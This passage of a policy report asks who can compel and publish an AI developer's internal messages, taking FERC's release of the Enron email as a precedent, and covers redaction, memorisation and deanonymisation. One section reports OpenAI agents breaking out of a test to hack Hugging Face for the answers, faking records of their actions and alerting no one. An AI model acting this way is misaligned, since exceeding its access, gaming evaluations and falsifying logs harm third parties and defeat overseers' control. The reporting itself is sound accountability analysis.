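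FERC also kept those investigations private because people might destroy evidence or coordinate their stories, and because companies might suffer unfair publicity before anyone had established the facts. These dangers are greatest while an investigation is open, so these reasons do not conflict with the earlier release. The concern about cooperation extends past the end of an investigation, because a company deciding whether to volunteer its email will care whether the agency might ever publish it.

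### What FERC held back

The objection that succeeded came from the US Attorney for the Southern District of Texas, who asked FERC to withhold particular documents because they could harm two criminal cases awaiting trial, as well as other investigations.

Rules of criminal procedure determine which evidence the defence may see before trial. The prosecutor explained that publication would bypass these rules and give defence lawyers information from companies unconnected to their clients' alleged crimes. Some of the documents also recorded what employees had told their companies' internal investigators. Defence lawyers could use these to learn what other people had said and who might be the next target. FERC agreed to withhold the documents under Exemption 7, which protects law enforcement records in circumstances such as when publication would interfere with a case or prevent a fair trial.

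Dynegy and Reliant also argued that publication could damage other agencies' investigations, but FERC rejected the argument. It had told each agency with an interest in the records about the planned release, and only the US Attorney had asked it to withhold particular documents. The companies had also not shown how publication would deny them a fair hearing.

The prosecutor succeeded partly by being specific. FERC's *Notice of Intent to Release Information and Opportunity to Comment* (2003) had warned that "conclusory statements" about confidentiality would not persuade the agency. Asking for specifics was reasonable, but FERC gave companies only a week to explain their objections, and its own claim that the public needed all of the material was very general.

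By May 2004, FERC said "well over 99%" of the documents were available. The rest were the prosecutor's documents, records from other federal agencies and personal information FERC had since removed.

### Why FERC waited

Members of the public, state agencies and Congress had been asking FERC for the records since 2000. FERC had kept them confidential because publishing them early could have obstructed its investigations. That risk would pass once it issued its report and related decisions, so it set the release for no earlier than 26 March, the day the commissioners were due to consider those decisions.

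FERC also expected the records to help people involved in later cases about the same events, so in at least 18 of its own cases it overrode protective orders that had kept some of the information secret.

In 2004 FERC claimed that it had released nothing during the investigation, which overlooked the internal papers it had published in May 2002.

Several companies had asked for more time or different procedures. FERC dealt with most of these requests briefly.

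| Who objected | What they wanted | FERC's answer |
|---|---|---|
| City of Tacoma and Port of Seattle | The 30 days' notice that federal law requires for new regulations | This was not a new regulation, and FERC's own rules required only five days |
| Dynegy, UBS and others | A chance to check the material before its release | Companies should already know what they had submitted |
| IDACORP Energy | Continued secrecy for information that FERC's FOIA officer had withheld | Staff decisions do not bind the commissioners |
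| El Paso Electric | A check of every document for legal privilege | Companies should have identified any privileged documents themselves, and checking them all would take too long |
| Duke Energy | Secrecy for documents filed with other agencies and shared with FERC as a courtesy | They were now FERC's documents |
| Reliant | Secrecy for settlement offers | FERC agreed, but did not expect to find any in these records |

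Waiting until the end of an investigation to publish records makes sense for an AI incident too. Publishing them early could help people hide evidence, while keeping them secret permanently would prevent the public from checking the agency's conclusions. But waiting only works if somebody is conducting an investigation that will end with a public report.

### What made the order possible

FERC justified the release mainly as a way to explain its decisions to the public. A statute also allowed it to publish, and it had finished its investigation. Most of FERC's reasoning would not apply to an incident at an AI developer if no agency issued findings about it.

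Even for Enron, that reasoning did not support publishing everything. The commissioners wrote that the public needed to see the information that "formed the basis" for their decisions, but they published almost everything they had collected. Their staff cannot have relied on all of the more than a million emails. Someone could accept FERC's argument and still think it should have published only the records its staff had used, perhaps with enough surrounding material for outsiders to check whether the selection was fair.

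One argument for publishing all the records is that an agency that chooses which evidence to publish can leave out whatever contradicts its findings. FERC had special reason to worry about looking selective, because it had approved the design of the California market it was investigating. But the commissioners did not make this argument in their order. They could also have addressed the concern by publishing only some of the records and letting a smaller group of outsiders examine the rest.

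Enron's bankruptcy also mattered, probably because it weakened the company's defense against the release. Enron did not comment on FERC's plan or ask for more time, and it first asked FERC to remove documents two days after they had gone online. It was still able to go to court after that, but by then people could already have copied the files. The bankruptcy did not give FERC any extra legal power. The commissioners did not rely on it, and they rejected objections from many companies that were still in business, such as Duke Energy and Merrill Lynch.

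An AI developer still in business would be much more likely than Enron was to sue before the release. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, a company can ask a court to stop a disclosure that is unlawful or "arbitrary and capricious". The agency has an advantage in these cases. According to the Department of Justice, one court held that an agency need only show that its prediction of the disclosure's effects is "as plausible as" the company's. But even an unsuccessful lawsuit could delay the release and give the developer time to identify the records it most needed to protect.

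FERC's order would also be difficult to use as a precedent, because the commissioners repeatedly called the case extraordinary. They used the word in March 2003 to explain why they were overriding concerns about commercial secrets, future cooperation and employees' privacy. FERC used it again in 2004 when it addressed legal privilege, and in the same order it refused to open records from related investigations. An AI developer could cite this to argue that FERC never meant mass publication to become normal.

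The commissioners gave no test for what counts as extraordinary. They mentioned the many inquiries into the energy crisis and the public's need to understand their decisions, but agencies often have important decisions to explain. Someone who wants to publish an AI developer's messages could argue that a serious incident is extraordinary too, but they would have to make that case themselves, because FERC never said how serious the harm had to be or why a smaller release would not have been enough.

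## Who can obtain and publish an AI developer's internal messages

FERC could demand Enron's records, and a statute let it publish them. An authority that investigates an AI developer may be able to demand records but not to publish them. A recent incident at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, shows the difference. Between August and November 2026, state attorneys general, members of both houses of Congress and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) all asked the company for records.

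### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, including a version of the Enron emails. The agents were supposed to be working in an isolated test environment, according to the Associated Press's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). They were taking a cybersecurity test, and Hugging Face concluded that they had broken in to get the answers, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

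The attack lasted about two and a half days. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. They also accessed five customer datasets. Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, summarised outside investigators' findings in a letter to OpenAI. About 1,200 agents had coordinated through an improvised message board, and some 700 took part in the attack. Some agents faked records of their actions, and none alerted a human. On 19 July agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

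OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. In late May one of its teams saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. In a technical report on 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

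The company wrote that report itself, after the events. Staff messages from the time could show what the people on call knew on 27 June, whether anyone had told them what the other team saw in May, and whether a manager took part in the decision to carry on. Several authorities have asked for records that might answer these questions.

### State attorneys general

California has gone furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). In such investigations, state law lets the attorney general demand documents, including internal email and chat, and ask a court to enforce the demand.

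Publishing the documents is much harder. Under section 11183 of the California Government Code, an officer who reveals subpoenaed information about a company's confidential business commits a misdemeanour and can no longer act for the department in any official capacity. The law lets officers report the information to the head of the department, share evidence with other prosecutors and agencies that agree to keep it confidential, and present it in court. But a California official who put a company's confidential mailboxes online, as FERC did with Enron's, could face prosecution.

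California may not have had much to publish anyway. When the state sued OpenAI on 16 November, its Attorney General's Office alleged in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to people outside the company. If so, California still had no internal messages almost seven weeks after serving the September subpoena. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to. It also said the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

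The lawsuit gives California another way to get the messages, because each side in a civil case can demand relevant documents from the other. The state could also lawfully make some of them public through court records, which California's court rules presume are open. A judge can seal a record only if another interest outweighs the public's right to see it. The state has asked for court orders, penalties and the surrender of profits, so any publication would be a side effect of the case.

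The state's complaint made public that OpenAI had told the attorney general's office it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint.

Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI before California did. In August its attorney general, Steve Marshall, demanded all potentially relevant documents, data and information to find out whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer-protection laws (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). In mid-September his chief counsel, Katherine Robertson, said the state "certainly hadn't received everything that we sought" (Knowles, *Katherine Robertson*, 2026). She said Alabama would find out what had happened before deciding on further legal action. If it sues, it too could use OpenAI's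 messages as evidence in open court. Whether it could publish them without suing depends on Alabama's rules about investigations and public records.

Other states have asked for less. Knowles (2026) reports in *AG Marshall joins 15-state demand for OpenAI records* that 15 attorneys general told OpenAI in early August to preserve its records. A preservation request does not entitle anyone to see a document, but it helps keep messages available for later release, since many companies delete old chats automatically. A company that expects a lawsuit has a legal duty to keep the relevant evidence, and after a letter from 15 states, OpenAI could hardly argue that it had not expected a lawsuit.

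### The Federal Trade Commission

*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the FTC began an investigation earlier in 2026 that covers OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In October the agency demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026).

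The FTC sent civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas, on 14 October. A company can ask the agency to narrow a demand, and the agency can ask a federal court to enforce it. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers documents about security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to a summary of Curi's article in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The FTC also reportedly plans to make top executives testify.

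A company's answer to an FTC demand could include many internal messages, but the FTC has to keep most of what it gets confidential. Under 15 U.S.C. § 57b-2, nobody outside the agency may examine the material in that answer unless the company consents or an exception applies. The same law exempts this material from FOIA, so a journalist cannot get it by filing a request. A separate statute lets the FTC publish information in the public interest, but not trade secrets or confidential commercial information.

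Unlike FERC in 2003, the FTC therefore has no statute that would get it around its confidentiality rules, however strong the public interest.

The main exceptions cover the FTC's own cases, other law enforcement agencies that promise confidentiality, and Congress. In its competition case against Facebook's owner, for example, the FTC publicly quoted a 2008 email in which Mark Zuckerberg wrote that "it is better to buy than compete". But the FTC published that email to support its own argument, and the rest of the material it had collected did not become public with it.

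The exception for Congress could matter more. The FTC cannot use these rules to refuse a request from a congressional committee. If the committee asks for information the company marked as confidential, the FTC only has to notify the company.

### Congress

Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, is one of the two members of Congress who have pressed OpenAI hardest for records. He opened an investigation in September and asked OpenAI for detailed internal communications and the reasoning behind its leaders' decisions (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). His letter had 16 questions and a deadline of 1 October. He complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its technical report (Solender and Curi, 2026, *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach*).

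Casar wrote to OpenAI on 10 August, asking it to release the agents' logs and answer a list of questions. OpenAI replied on 31 August and pointed to its own publications and to reports by outside researchers. Casar called the reply insufficient and repeated several questions he considered unanswered.

Some of these questions were about what the agents had done, such as how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission. Others were about decisions by staff. Casar asked how OpenAI had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework (its policy for handling dangerous capabilities), who classified them and when, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the test began. OpenAI could answer such questions in a paragraph, and its internal messages would let someone check whether that answer was true.

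Neither letter forced OpenAI to hand over anything, because a letter from a member of Congress is only a request. As a member of the House minority, Casar could not issue a subpoena on his own. Hawley is better placed because the Senate's rules let committees and subcommittees subpoena documents, expressly including correspondence, although a chair usually needs either a vote or the agreement of the other party's senior member.

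Once a committee has the documents, it can publish them more freely than any of the agencies can. The Speech or Debate Clause of the US Constitution protects members of Congress from being sued or prosecuted for their legislative work. At a subcommittee hearing in 1971, Senator Mike Gravel read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War, and placed all 47 volumes in the record. The Supreme Court held in *Gravel v. United States* (1972) that the clause protected what he did at the hearing. A committee could probably put an AI developer's email into a hearing record in the same way, even if the company called it a trade secret.

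The protection did not cover Gravel's arrangement with a private publisher to print the papers as a book. In *Doe v. McMillan* (1973), which concerned a House report that named schoolchildren, the Court held that officials who distribute a report to the general public may lack the members' immunity. A committee that put whole mailboxes on the web could run into the same problem. An investigation must also serve a legislative purpose, since the Court held in *Watkins v. United States* (1957) that Congress has no power "to expose for the sake of exposure". An investigation could easily meet that requirement while Congress is considering bills to regulate AI, but this would better justify publishing the messages that bear on a bill than publishing everything.

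Some requests from Congress are meant to inform government agencies rather than the public. Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). The agencies could assess the models without publishing any of the company's internal messages.

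### The European Commission

The European Commission enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that apply to general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Under Article 91, it can ask a developer for the technical documentation the Act requires and any other information it needs to check compliance. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses a request or gives a misleading answer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

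Article 91 does not mention email or chat, but the Commission could presumably ask for particular messages if it needed them to check compliance, for example to find out when a company learned of a serious incident. A request for whole mailboxes would be harder to justify, because Article 78 tells authorities to ask only for data that is strictly necessary.

OpenAI could also argue that the Act does not cover the incident. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The agents were taking an internal test, and the model mainly responsible was one that OpenAI used only for its own research.

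Article 78 also requires the Commission to protect confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code, except where EU trade-secret law permits disclosure, for instance to expose wrongdoing. People can request the Commission's documents under the EU's general rules on access, but the Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless the public interest overrides that harm.

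The Act also requires authorities to delete the data they collect once they no longer need it for its original purpose. FERC did almost the opposite when it released Enron's emails to the public. If the Commission collected a developer's messages and followed this rule, historians might not find them in its files twenty years later.

### Incident reports under state law

Two state laws require AI developers to report serious incidents without waiting for a subpoena, but neither will produce a collection of internal messages like the Enron email. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

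Under California's SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The report includes the incident's date, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the office will publish a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information.

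The definition of an incident is also narrow. A developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, which nobody has reported in the Hugging Face case. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents' faked records might qualify, but OpenAI could dispute that.

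The RAISE Act requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours and include a brief description of it. New York's freedom of information law already lets agencies withhold trade secrets and records whose release would interfere with a law enforcement investigation.

These laws could still help an investigator, because a company that files a report admits that it knew about the incident by a certain date. But the report is another finished account, and the developer does not have to attach the underlying messages.

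### How lawsuits open company email

Most of the internal email that the public has seen from AI companies came out through private lawsuits. The plaintiffs wanted to win money or change how a company behaved, and the email became public as a byproduct. It first passed through a series of steps, each of which removed most of the messages that remained.

Before an American civil trial, the two sides exchange documents in a process called discovery. In federal court, a party can ask for anything that is relevant to a claim or defence, is not legally privileged, and is worth the effort of producing given what is at stake. A company that receives a request searches its email and chat, has its lawyers review the results, and sends the relevant messages to its opponent.

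The public does not see internal messages during discovery. The judge usually issues a protective order, which limits who may read the documents and how they may use them. A company can mark its most sensitive files so that only the other side's lawyers may read them. The Supreme Court held in *Seattle Times Co. v. Rhinehart* (1984) that a court could stop a newspaper from publishing what it had obtained through discovery in its own case.

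A message can become public when one side uses it in court, for example by attaching it to a motion that asks the judge to decide part of the case. To keep it secret, the company must ask the judge to seal it. Federal courts in California, where many AI companies are based, require "compelling reasons" to seal a document that bears on the merits of a case. Protecting a real trade secret may qualify, but avoiding embarrassment does not. The judge can refuse the request, or unseal the document later. Messages that a lawyer shows the jury at trial normally become public too.

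*Musk v. Altman* has made more of OpenAI's internal history public than any regulator has. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2024, claiming that they had betrayed its original purpose. The case went to trial in 2026. The court record includes years of email among the founders and private notes by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

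Others soon used this material. Economic Security Project, a campaign group, cited text messages between Altman and two Microsoft executives when it pressed California's attorney general to re-examine OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional company. The group argued that the messages raised serious questions about whether Microsoft had hand-picked OpenAI's board. It could use the evidence whether or not either side in the lawsuit shared its aims.

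The second big source is a set of copyright cases in New York, in which news publishers and authors are suing OpenAI and Microsoft over the text used to train their models. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over internal Slack messages about why it had deleted two collections of pirated books, although OpenAI had argued that the messages were legally privileged. The court also ordered it to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. This material goes to the plaintiffs' lawyers, and the public can read only what has since appeared in open or unsealed filings.

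### Why court exhibits give a skewed picture

Lawyers choose exhibits to win, so the messages that reach the public are not typical of what staff wrote, even if every message is genuine and no lawyer lies. Suppose an AI developer's staff raised 100 safety concerns in a year, and managers dealt with 90 properly and brushed aside ten. Someone sues, and the plaintiff's lawyers put all ten bad cases in evidence. The company's lawyers respond with five good ones. The public sees 15 concerns and learns that managers ignored two thirds of them, although managers ignored only one in ten of all the concerns raised.

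A company can partly correct selective quotation of its messages in court. It can put its own messages in evidence, and a federal rule lets it insist that the court also consider the rest of a document if fairness requires it. OpenAI did something similar outside court in January 2026. After Musk's lawyers quoted Brockman's notes about turning OpenAI into a for-profit company without Musk, OpenAI accused Musk of quoting selectively and published more of the surrounding text on its website. Readers could then compare the two versions, but both sides had chosen what to show them.

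The subject of the lawsuit causes a different kind of bias. Musk's case was mainly about OpenAI's structure and its founders' promises, and the publishers' case is about copying. A tester's warning might never come up in either, because it would not help anyone prove their claim. Publishing whole mailboxes, as FERC did, would at least let later readers look for one.

Lawsuits are also slow and unpredictable. Musk's case took about two years to reach trial, and some of the email was by then around ten years old. Many cases settle before trial, and messages that neither side has filed then usually stay under the protective order. A plaintiff also needs a legal claim and can't sue just to read a company's email. Hugging Face or one of its customers might have a claim after the July incident, but they could accept a settlement that kept the evidence private.

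California's lawsuit is more promising because it is about the incident itself. The state accuses OpenAI of ignoring or missing the early warnings, so it has a reason to ask what staff knew about them. Its lawyers would still choose the messages that best supported that accusation.

### Who has FERC's combination of powers

| Authority | Can it compel internal messages? | Can it publish them? | Status in late 2026 |
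|---|---|---|---|
| California attorney general | Yes, by subpoena | Confidential material only through legal proceedings | Sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had thwarted the investigation |
| Alabama attorney general | Yes, by subpoena | In a lawsuit; otherwise depends on state law | Subpoena issued in August; answer incomplete in mid-September |
| Other states in the August letter | Not by letter | Depends on each state's law | Asked OpenAI to preserve records |
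| FTC | Yes, by civil investigative demand | Very little, except in its own cases | Sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October |
| Senate subcommittee (Hawley) | Yes, if it issues a subpoena | Yes, as part of its legislative work | Asked for internal communications by 1 October |
| Casar | No | Yes, as part of his legislative work | Called OpenAI's reply insufficient on 2 September |
| European Commission | Yes, if needed to check compliance | Not trade secrets or confidential business information | Power to fine developers began on 2 August |
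| Opponents in a civil lawsuit | Yes, if relevant and not privileged | Only what reaches the open court record | Has already opened some of OpenAI's email and texts |

None of the regulators or attorneys general in the table clearly has FERC's combination of powers. A congressional committee comes closest, because it can issue a subpoena and publish what it receives, but Hawley and Casar sent letters rather than subpoenas. FERC's staff had also just finished an investigation when the Enron email went online, and a committee has no equivalent. It would have to work out which messages mattered itself, or publish them without knowing which ones did.

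The FTC and a congressional committee could also obtain and publish a developer's messages together. The FTC could collect the messages under its demands, and the committee could then ask for them and place some in the public record. The FTC would have to warn the company about any request for material the company had marked confidential, which would give it time to argue for redactions.

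## Removing personal data before release

FERC published Enron's email before checking it for personal data. The clean-up took more than a year, and ten years later people were still finding social security numbers in copies of the email. An AI developer's messages would contain the same kinds of personal data, and probably other kinds, such as users' conversations with a chatbot.

### How FERC came to withdraw the email

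FERC gave companies a weekend to point out personal data, and Enron did not point out any. FERC would not take on "the overwhelming task of combing the collectively massive records" itself, so the mailboxes went online without being checked for personal data.

Two days after the release, Enron filed the first of seven motions to have FERC take down parts of it, mainly to protect its employees. Employees also called FERC's Enforcement Hotline because their details were on the internet. On 4 April Enron went to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2003), the US government's official journal, Enron wanted all of its email taken offline for ten days, or longer if the court saw fit, so that certain information could be removed.

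On 7 April, when the Enron email had been public for twelve days, the court ordered FERC to take it all down until further notice. The court refused Enron's request for a writ of mandamus, a stronger order that compels an agency to act. FERC announced the same day that it would remove the email until 24 April. The court later put the case on hold at Enron's request.

According to FERC's *Third Order on Re-Release of Data Removed from Public Accessibility* (2004), a court ordered the email taken offline. The FERC order mentions no ruling on whether FERC could lawfully publish employees' personal data. People have sometimes misremembered this. For example, eDiscovery Daily Blog's *Some Additional Perspective on the EDRM Enron Data Set "Controversy"* quotes a lawyer's view that the email's legal status was clear because a court had refused to block its publication.

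FERC set up an email address where current and former Enron employees, and anyone else whose details were in the files, could send objections until 17 April. They had to describe each document well enough for staff to find it. This was hard for former employees, who could no longer search the email because FERC had just taken it down.

In a later order, FERC accused Enron of trying "to cover up its own lack of diligence". This is a fair criticism of the company, because it had three weeks' notice of the release. But the social security numbers belonged to Enron's employees, and FERC had not asked them about releasing the data.

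### What FERC's staff withheld

Companies and individuals asked FERC to remove 141,379 documents permanently, about 8% of the Enron emails it had taken down. Many requests overlapped, so the number of distinct documents was 124,697. FERC put everything else back online, and its staff then reviewed only the documents named in the requests.

The reviewers worked through these daily and met regularly with senior investigators to discuss how documents related to the case. FERC announced the results in three orders.

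| Date of order | Re-released | Withheld | Share withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2003 | 12,057 | 5,128 | 30% |
| 23 December 2003 | 52,828 | 15,806 | 23% |
| 8 March 2004 | 30,727 | 8,151 | 21% |
| Total | 95,612 | 29,085 | 23% |

The withheld documents contained social security numbers, home telephone numbers, performance evaluations, personal photographs and spam. Those FERC re-released included evidence for the investigation, but also news clippings, meeting notices and blank emails. FERC later said that over 76% of the disputed emails were "in fact related to the investigation". That figure is the share FERC re-released, and the true share must be lower because some of those emails were blank.

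These totals changed slightly when Enron asked FERC to reconsider. Enron objected to the re-release of 255 documents from the first order, 1,250 from the second and 131 from the third, or 1.7% of everything the staff had cleared. FERC admitted that its staff had "inadvertently" cleared some documents with personal information, and agreed to keep those offline. It rejected other objections because the documents were about ordinary business such as energy trading and power outages. Enron had also made mistakes. It originally objected to 4,169 documents from the second order, but dropped 70% of those objections after checking them.

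The staff missed some personal data even in documents that someone had already flagged as sensitive. They would probably have missed more in the rest of the email, where nobody had told them what to look for.

FERC's software also could not black out part of a document. California's attorney general and several other parties asked for redacted copies of documents containing both personal data and evidence. FERC refused, because its staff would have had to print each one, redact it by hand and scan it back in. It thought few such documents existed, if any. But if an email described a trading scheme and ended with the sender's home telephone number, FERC had to publish or withhold the whole email.

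### What the review missed

In the spring of 2013, BeyondRecognition tested its redaction software on the large EDRM version of the email and found more than 7,500 unredacted social security numbers, credit card numbers, birth dates, home addresses and phone numbers. Nelson (2013), in *Wow. EDRM/FERC/Enron Data Privacy Breaches*, points out that publicising this was good for the company's business, but EDRM acknowledged the problem. Research teams around the world had been using the same files for years, and BeyondRecognition itself had worked with the files for months before it noticed the personal data.

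EDRM took its versions of the Enron emails offline. On 15 May 2013, EDRM and the software company Nuix republished one of them after removing more than 10,000 items (EDRM, 2013). These included 60 with credit card numbers, 572 with social security or other national identity numbers, 292 with birth dates, and 532 with highly personal information such as medical or legal matters. The number of people affected was much larger than the number of items, because a single contact list could hold the home addresses and card numbers of dozens of staff. The 572 items with identity numbers covered thousands of people.

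The cleaned version still contained personal data. Another software company, Index Engines, soon reported finding many more social security numbers in it and published redacted examples. In December, AIIM (2013), a trade association for information managers, described a further search by ZyLAB that found tax forms, health information and indecent pictures. All of these companies had software to sell, but each new tool found material that the previous one had missed.

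EDRM's team decided to remove whole documents instead of blacking out the sensitive parts. Older copies of the email were still in circulation, so readers could have seen which documents were redacted and looked up the originals. Removing documents makes this harder, but anyone with both versions can still use a computer to list the differences and find what was removed.

According to EnronData, EDRM now offers only the cleaned version, but earlier copies remain on other people's computers. *Lessons from EDRM/FERC/Enron Data Privacy Breaches* (Dissent, 2013) noted that nobody knew how many people had downloaded them, and that some people whose information was exposed might never have heard that it was public.

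The recent version on Hugging Face comes from a more cautious clean-up. Its publishers removed 727 messages with home contact details, 156 about serious or stigmatised medical conditions, 95 with government identity numbers, and smaller numbers in other categories. They also removed 34,554 attachments because their software could not extract any text to check. Most of these were small images, media files and fonts, so the clean-up probably removed a lot of harmless material. The publishers still warn that personal data may remain.

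The popular Carnegie Mellon version has no attachments, so it leaves out the spreadsheets with the most sensitive personal data. But *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026) counted 168,202 different email addresses and 23,878 phone numbers in it. Many of these must be business contact details, which are not very sensitive, but some are private. In 2013 a journalist for MIT Technology Review browsed a few hundred messages sent by Vincent Kaminski, Enron's head of research. They contained a home phone number, his wife's name and an unflattering opinion of a former colleague.

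A search for social security numbers would not find that opinion. Kaminski said the publication of his messages about personnel complaints and job candidates disturbed him most. One person he had interviewed was upset to find the messages online.

### How much a good search leaves behind

Suppose an AI developer wants to publish 500,000 messages and 2% of them contain something sensitive, a plausible share since FERC ended up withholding roughly 2% of Enron's email. The developer has to find those 10,000 messages, and how many it misses depends on the recall of its search.

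| Recall | Sensitive messages found | Sensitive messages published |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9,500 | 500 |
| 99% | 9,900 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9,990 | 10 |

Finding 95% of the sensitive messages would be a very good result. Computer-assisted legal searches of Enron's email found about 77% of the relevant documents on average, a rate that would leave about 2,300 of every 10,000 sensitive messages in the release. Those searches were for documents on a topic. Social security numbers are much easier to find because they follow a fixed pattern, but remarks about a colleague's drinking have no such pattern.

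Measuring recall by message can also hide how much damage one missed email does. In 2015 Jeb Bush, a former governor of Florida, published his emails from his time in office. A data protection firm found nearly 13,000 social security numbers in them, according to Fortune (2015). About 12,500 were in a spreadsheet embedded in a PowerPoint slide attached to one email. A search could have had 99.9% recall by message and still missed almost all the numbers.

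Releasing fewer messages is the easiest way to publish fewer sensitive ones. If the developer in the example first narrowed the release to the 20,000 messages relevant to the incident, and 2% of those were sensitive, a search with 99% recall would miss four sensitive messages. A search of the full collection would need 99.96% recall to miss only four.

### Language models that learned from the email

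Deleting email from a website also has no effect on language models that have already learned from it. These models learn by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text, and Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that they can sometimes reproduce parts of it exactly. Over the next two years, other researchers got models to produce people's contact details, and found that larger models and repeated text made this more likely.

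Some of those results may have been guesses. A model that has never seen Jane Smith's address at Enron can still guess jane.smith@enron.com. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested older models on contact details from web pages in 32 languages. Nearly all the correct answers came when the prompt already contained much of the answer, and without such hints the models almost never got one right.

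Two other studies from 2026 tested models on the Enron email itself, and both separated real details from invented ones. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) gave a total of 315,000 prompts to seven fairly small models, all trained on a public collection of text that includes the email. They checked every email address and phone number in the output against that collection and found 1,843 real addresses and 1,091 real phone numbers.

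Extracting real email addresses took no special knowledge. When Makhlouf and colleagues gave the largest model nothing but a blank email header 5,000 times, it produced an average of 374 real addresses. Among four models that were otherwise alike, the number of real addresses per 5,000 blank headers rose from one for the smallest to 263 for the largest. The models reproduced only three of the 1,806 addresses that appeared once in the text, but 27% of those that appeared at least 50 times. Phone numbers in email signatures are at risk from this kind of repetition, since every reply copies them again.

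Most of what looked like personal data in model output was made up. In one test, a model wrote an average of 1,632 different strings that looked like email addresses, but only 27 were real. Counting every plausible address as a leak would greatly overstate the amount of leaked personal data.

Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, tested much larger models. They dropped every address guessable from a standard pattern, such as first name, dot, last name, which left 200 harder ones. Given each person's name and repeated attempts, DeepSeek-V3.1 produced 15.5% of these addresses. After further training on about a thousand factual questions that contained no personal data, it produced 37%. As a check, Zhang and Mireshghallah asked for the addresses of 100 people who did not exist. The smallest of their three models,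 whose results on this check they describe in detail, never produced any of these addresses, so its improvement did not come from guessing more freely.

A developer could therefore test a model, find that it rarely gives out personal data, and then make it do so more often by training it on something unrelated. The developer might not notice, because after such training the models scored about as well on a general knowledge test as before and refused requests about as often.

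The harm from these leaks is probably small, because Enron is gone and its addresses are out of use. The experiments also tested only for contact details, not for how often a model would reveal that a named employee had been ill. But models can reproduce longer passages too. *PrivacyGuard* (2025) reports that one model with 12 billion parameters could continue Enron messages with their original wording in roughly 1% to 7% of tests, depending on the method and how close the match had to be. If a company published its messages today, AI developers could have them in their training data long before anyone finished removing the personal data.

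### Why removing names is not enough

Suppose an AI developer has a team of twelve who test whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. The company publishes their messages and replaces each name with a code. In one message, Employee 7 mentions a conference in Vienna the week before, and in another, an old job in a virology lab. The conference website lists two speakers from the company, only one of whom is a virologist, so a reader can work out who Employee 7 is. Colleagues could do so without the website. Anyone who identifies Employee 7 also knows who wrote everything else under that code, perhaps including a complaint about a manager.

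The company could use a new code for each person in every message, but then readers could not tell whether the person who raised a warning in May also approved the release in July, which investigators often need to establish. It would be better to keep each person's code consistent, name the senior people who made the decisions, and remove messages about private matters. Junior staff would still be fairly easy to identify, and the company should tell them so before it publishes the emails.

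This kind of detective work used to take hours per person, which protected most people. AI has made it cheap. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They summarised each person's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and asked an AI agent to identify the person by searching the web. The agent correctly identified 226 people (67%), named the wrong person in 25 cases, and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

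People who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, so they are easier to find than most anonymous users. But staff at a well-known AI company are probably easy to find too, since many have professional profiles, published papers and recorded talks. At those prices, someone could try to identify 150 people, about the number of mailboxes in the Enron corpus, for at most $600.

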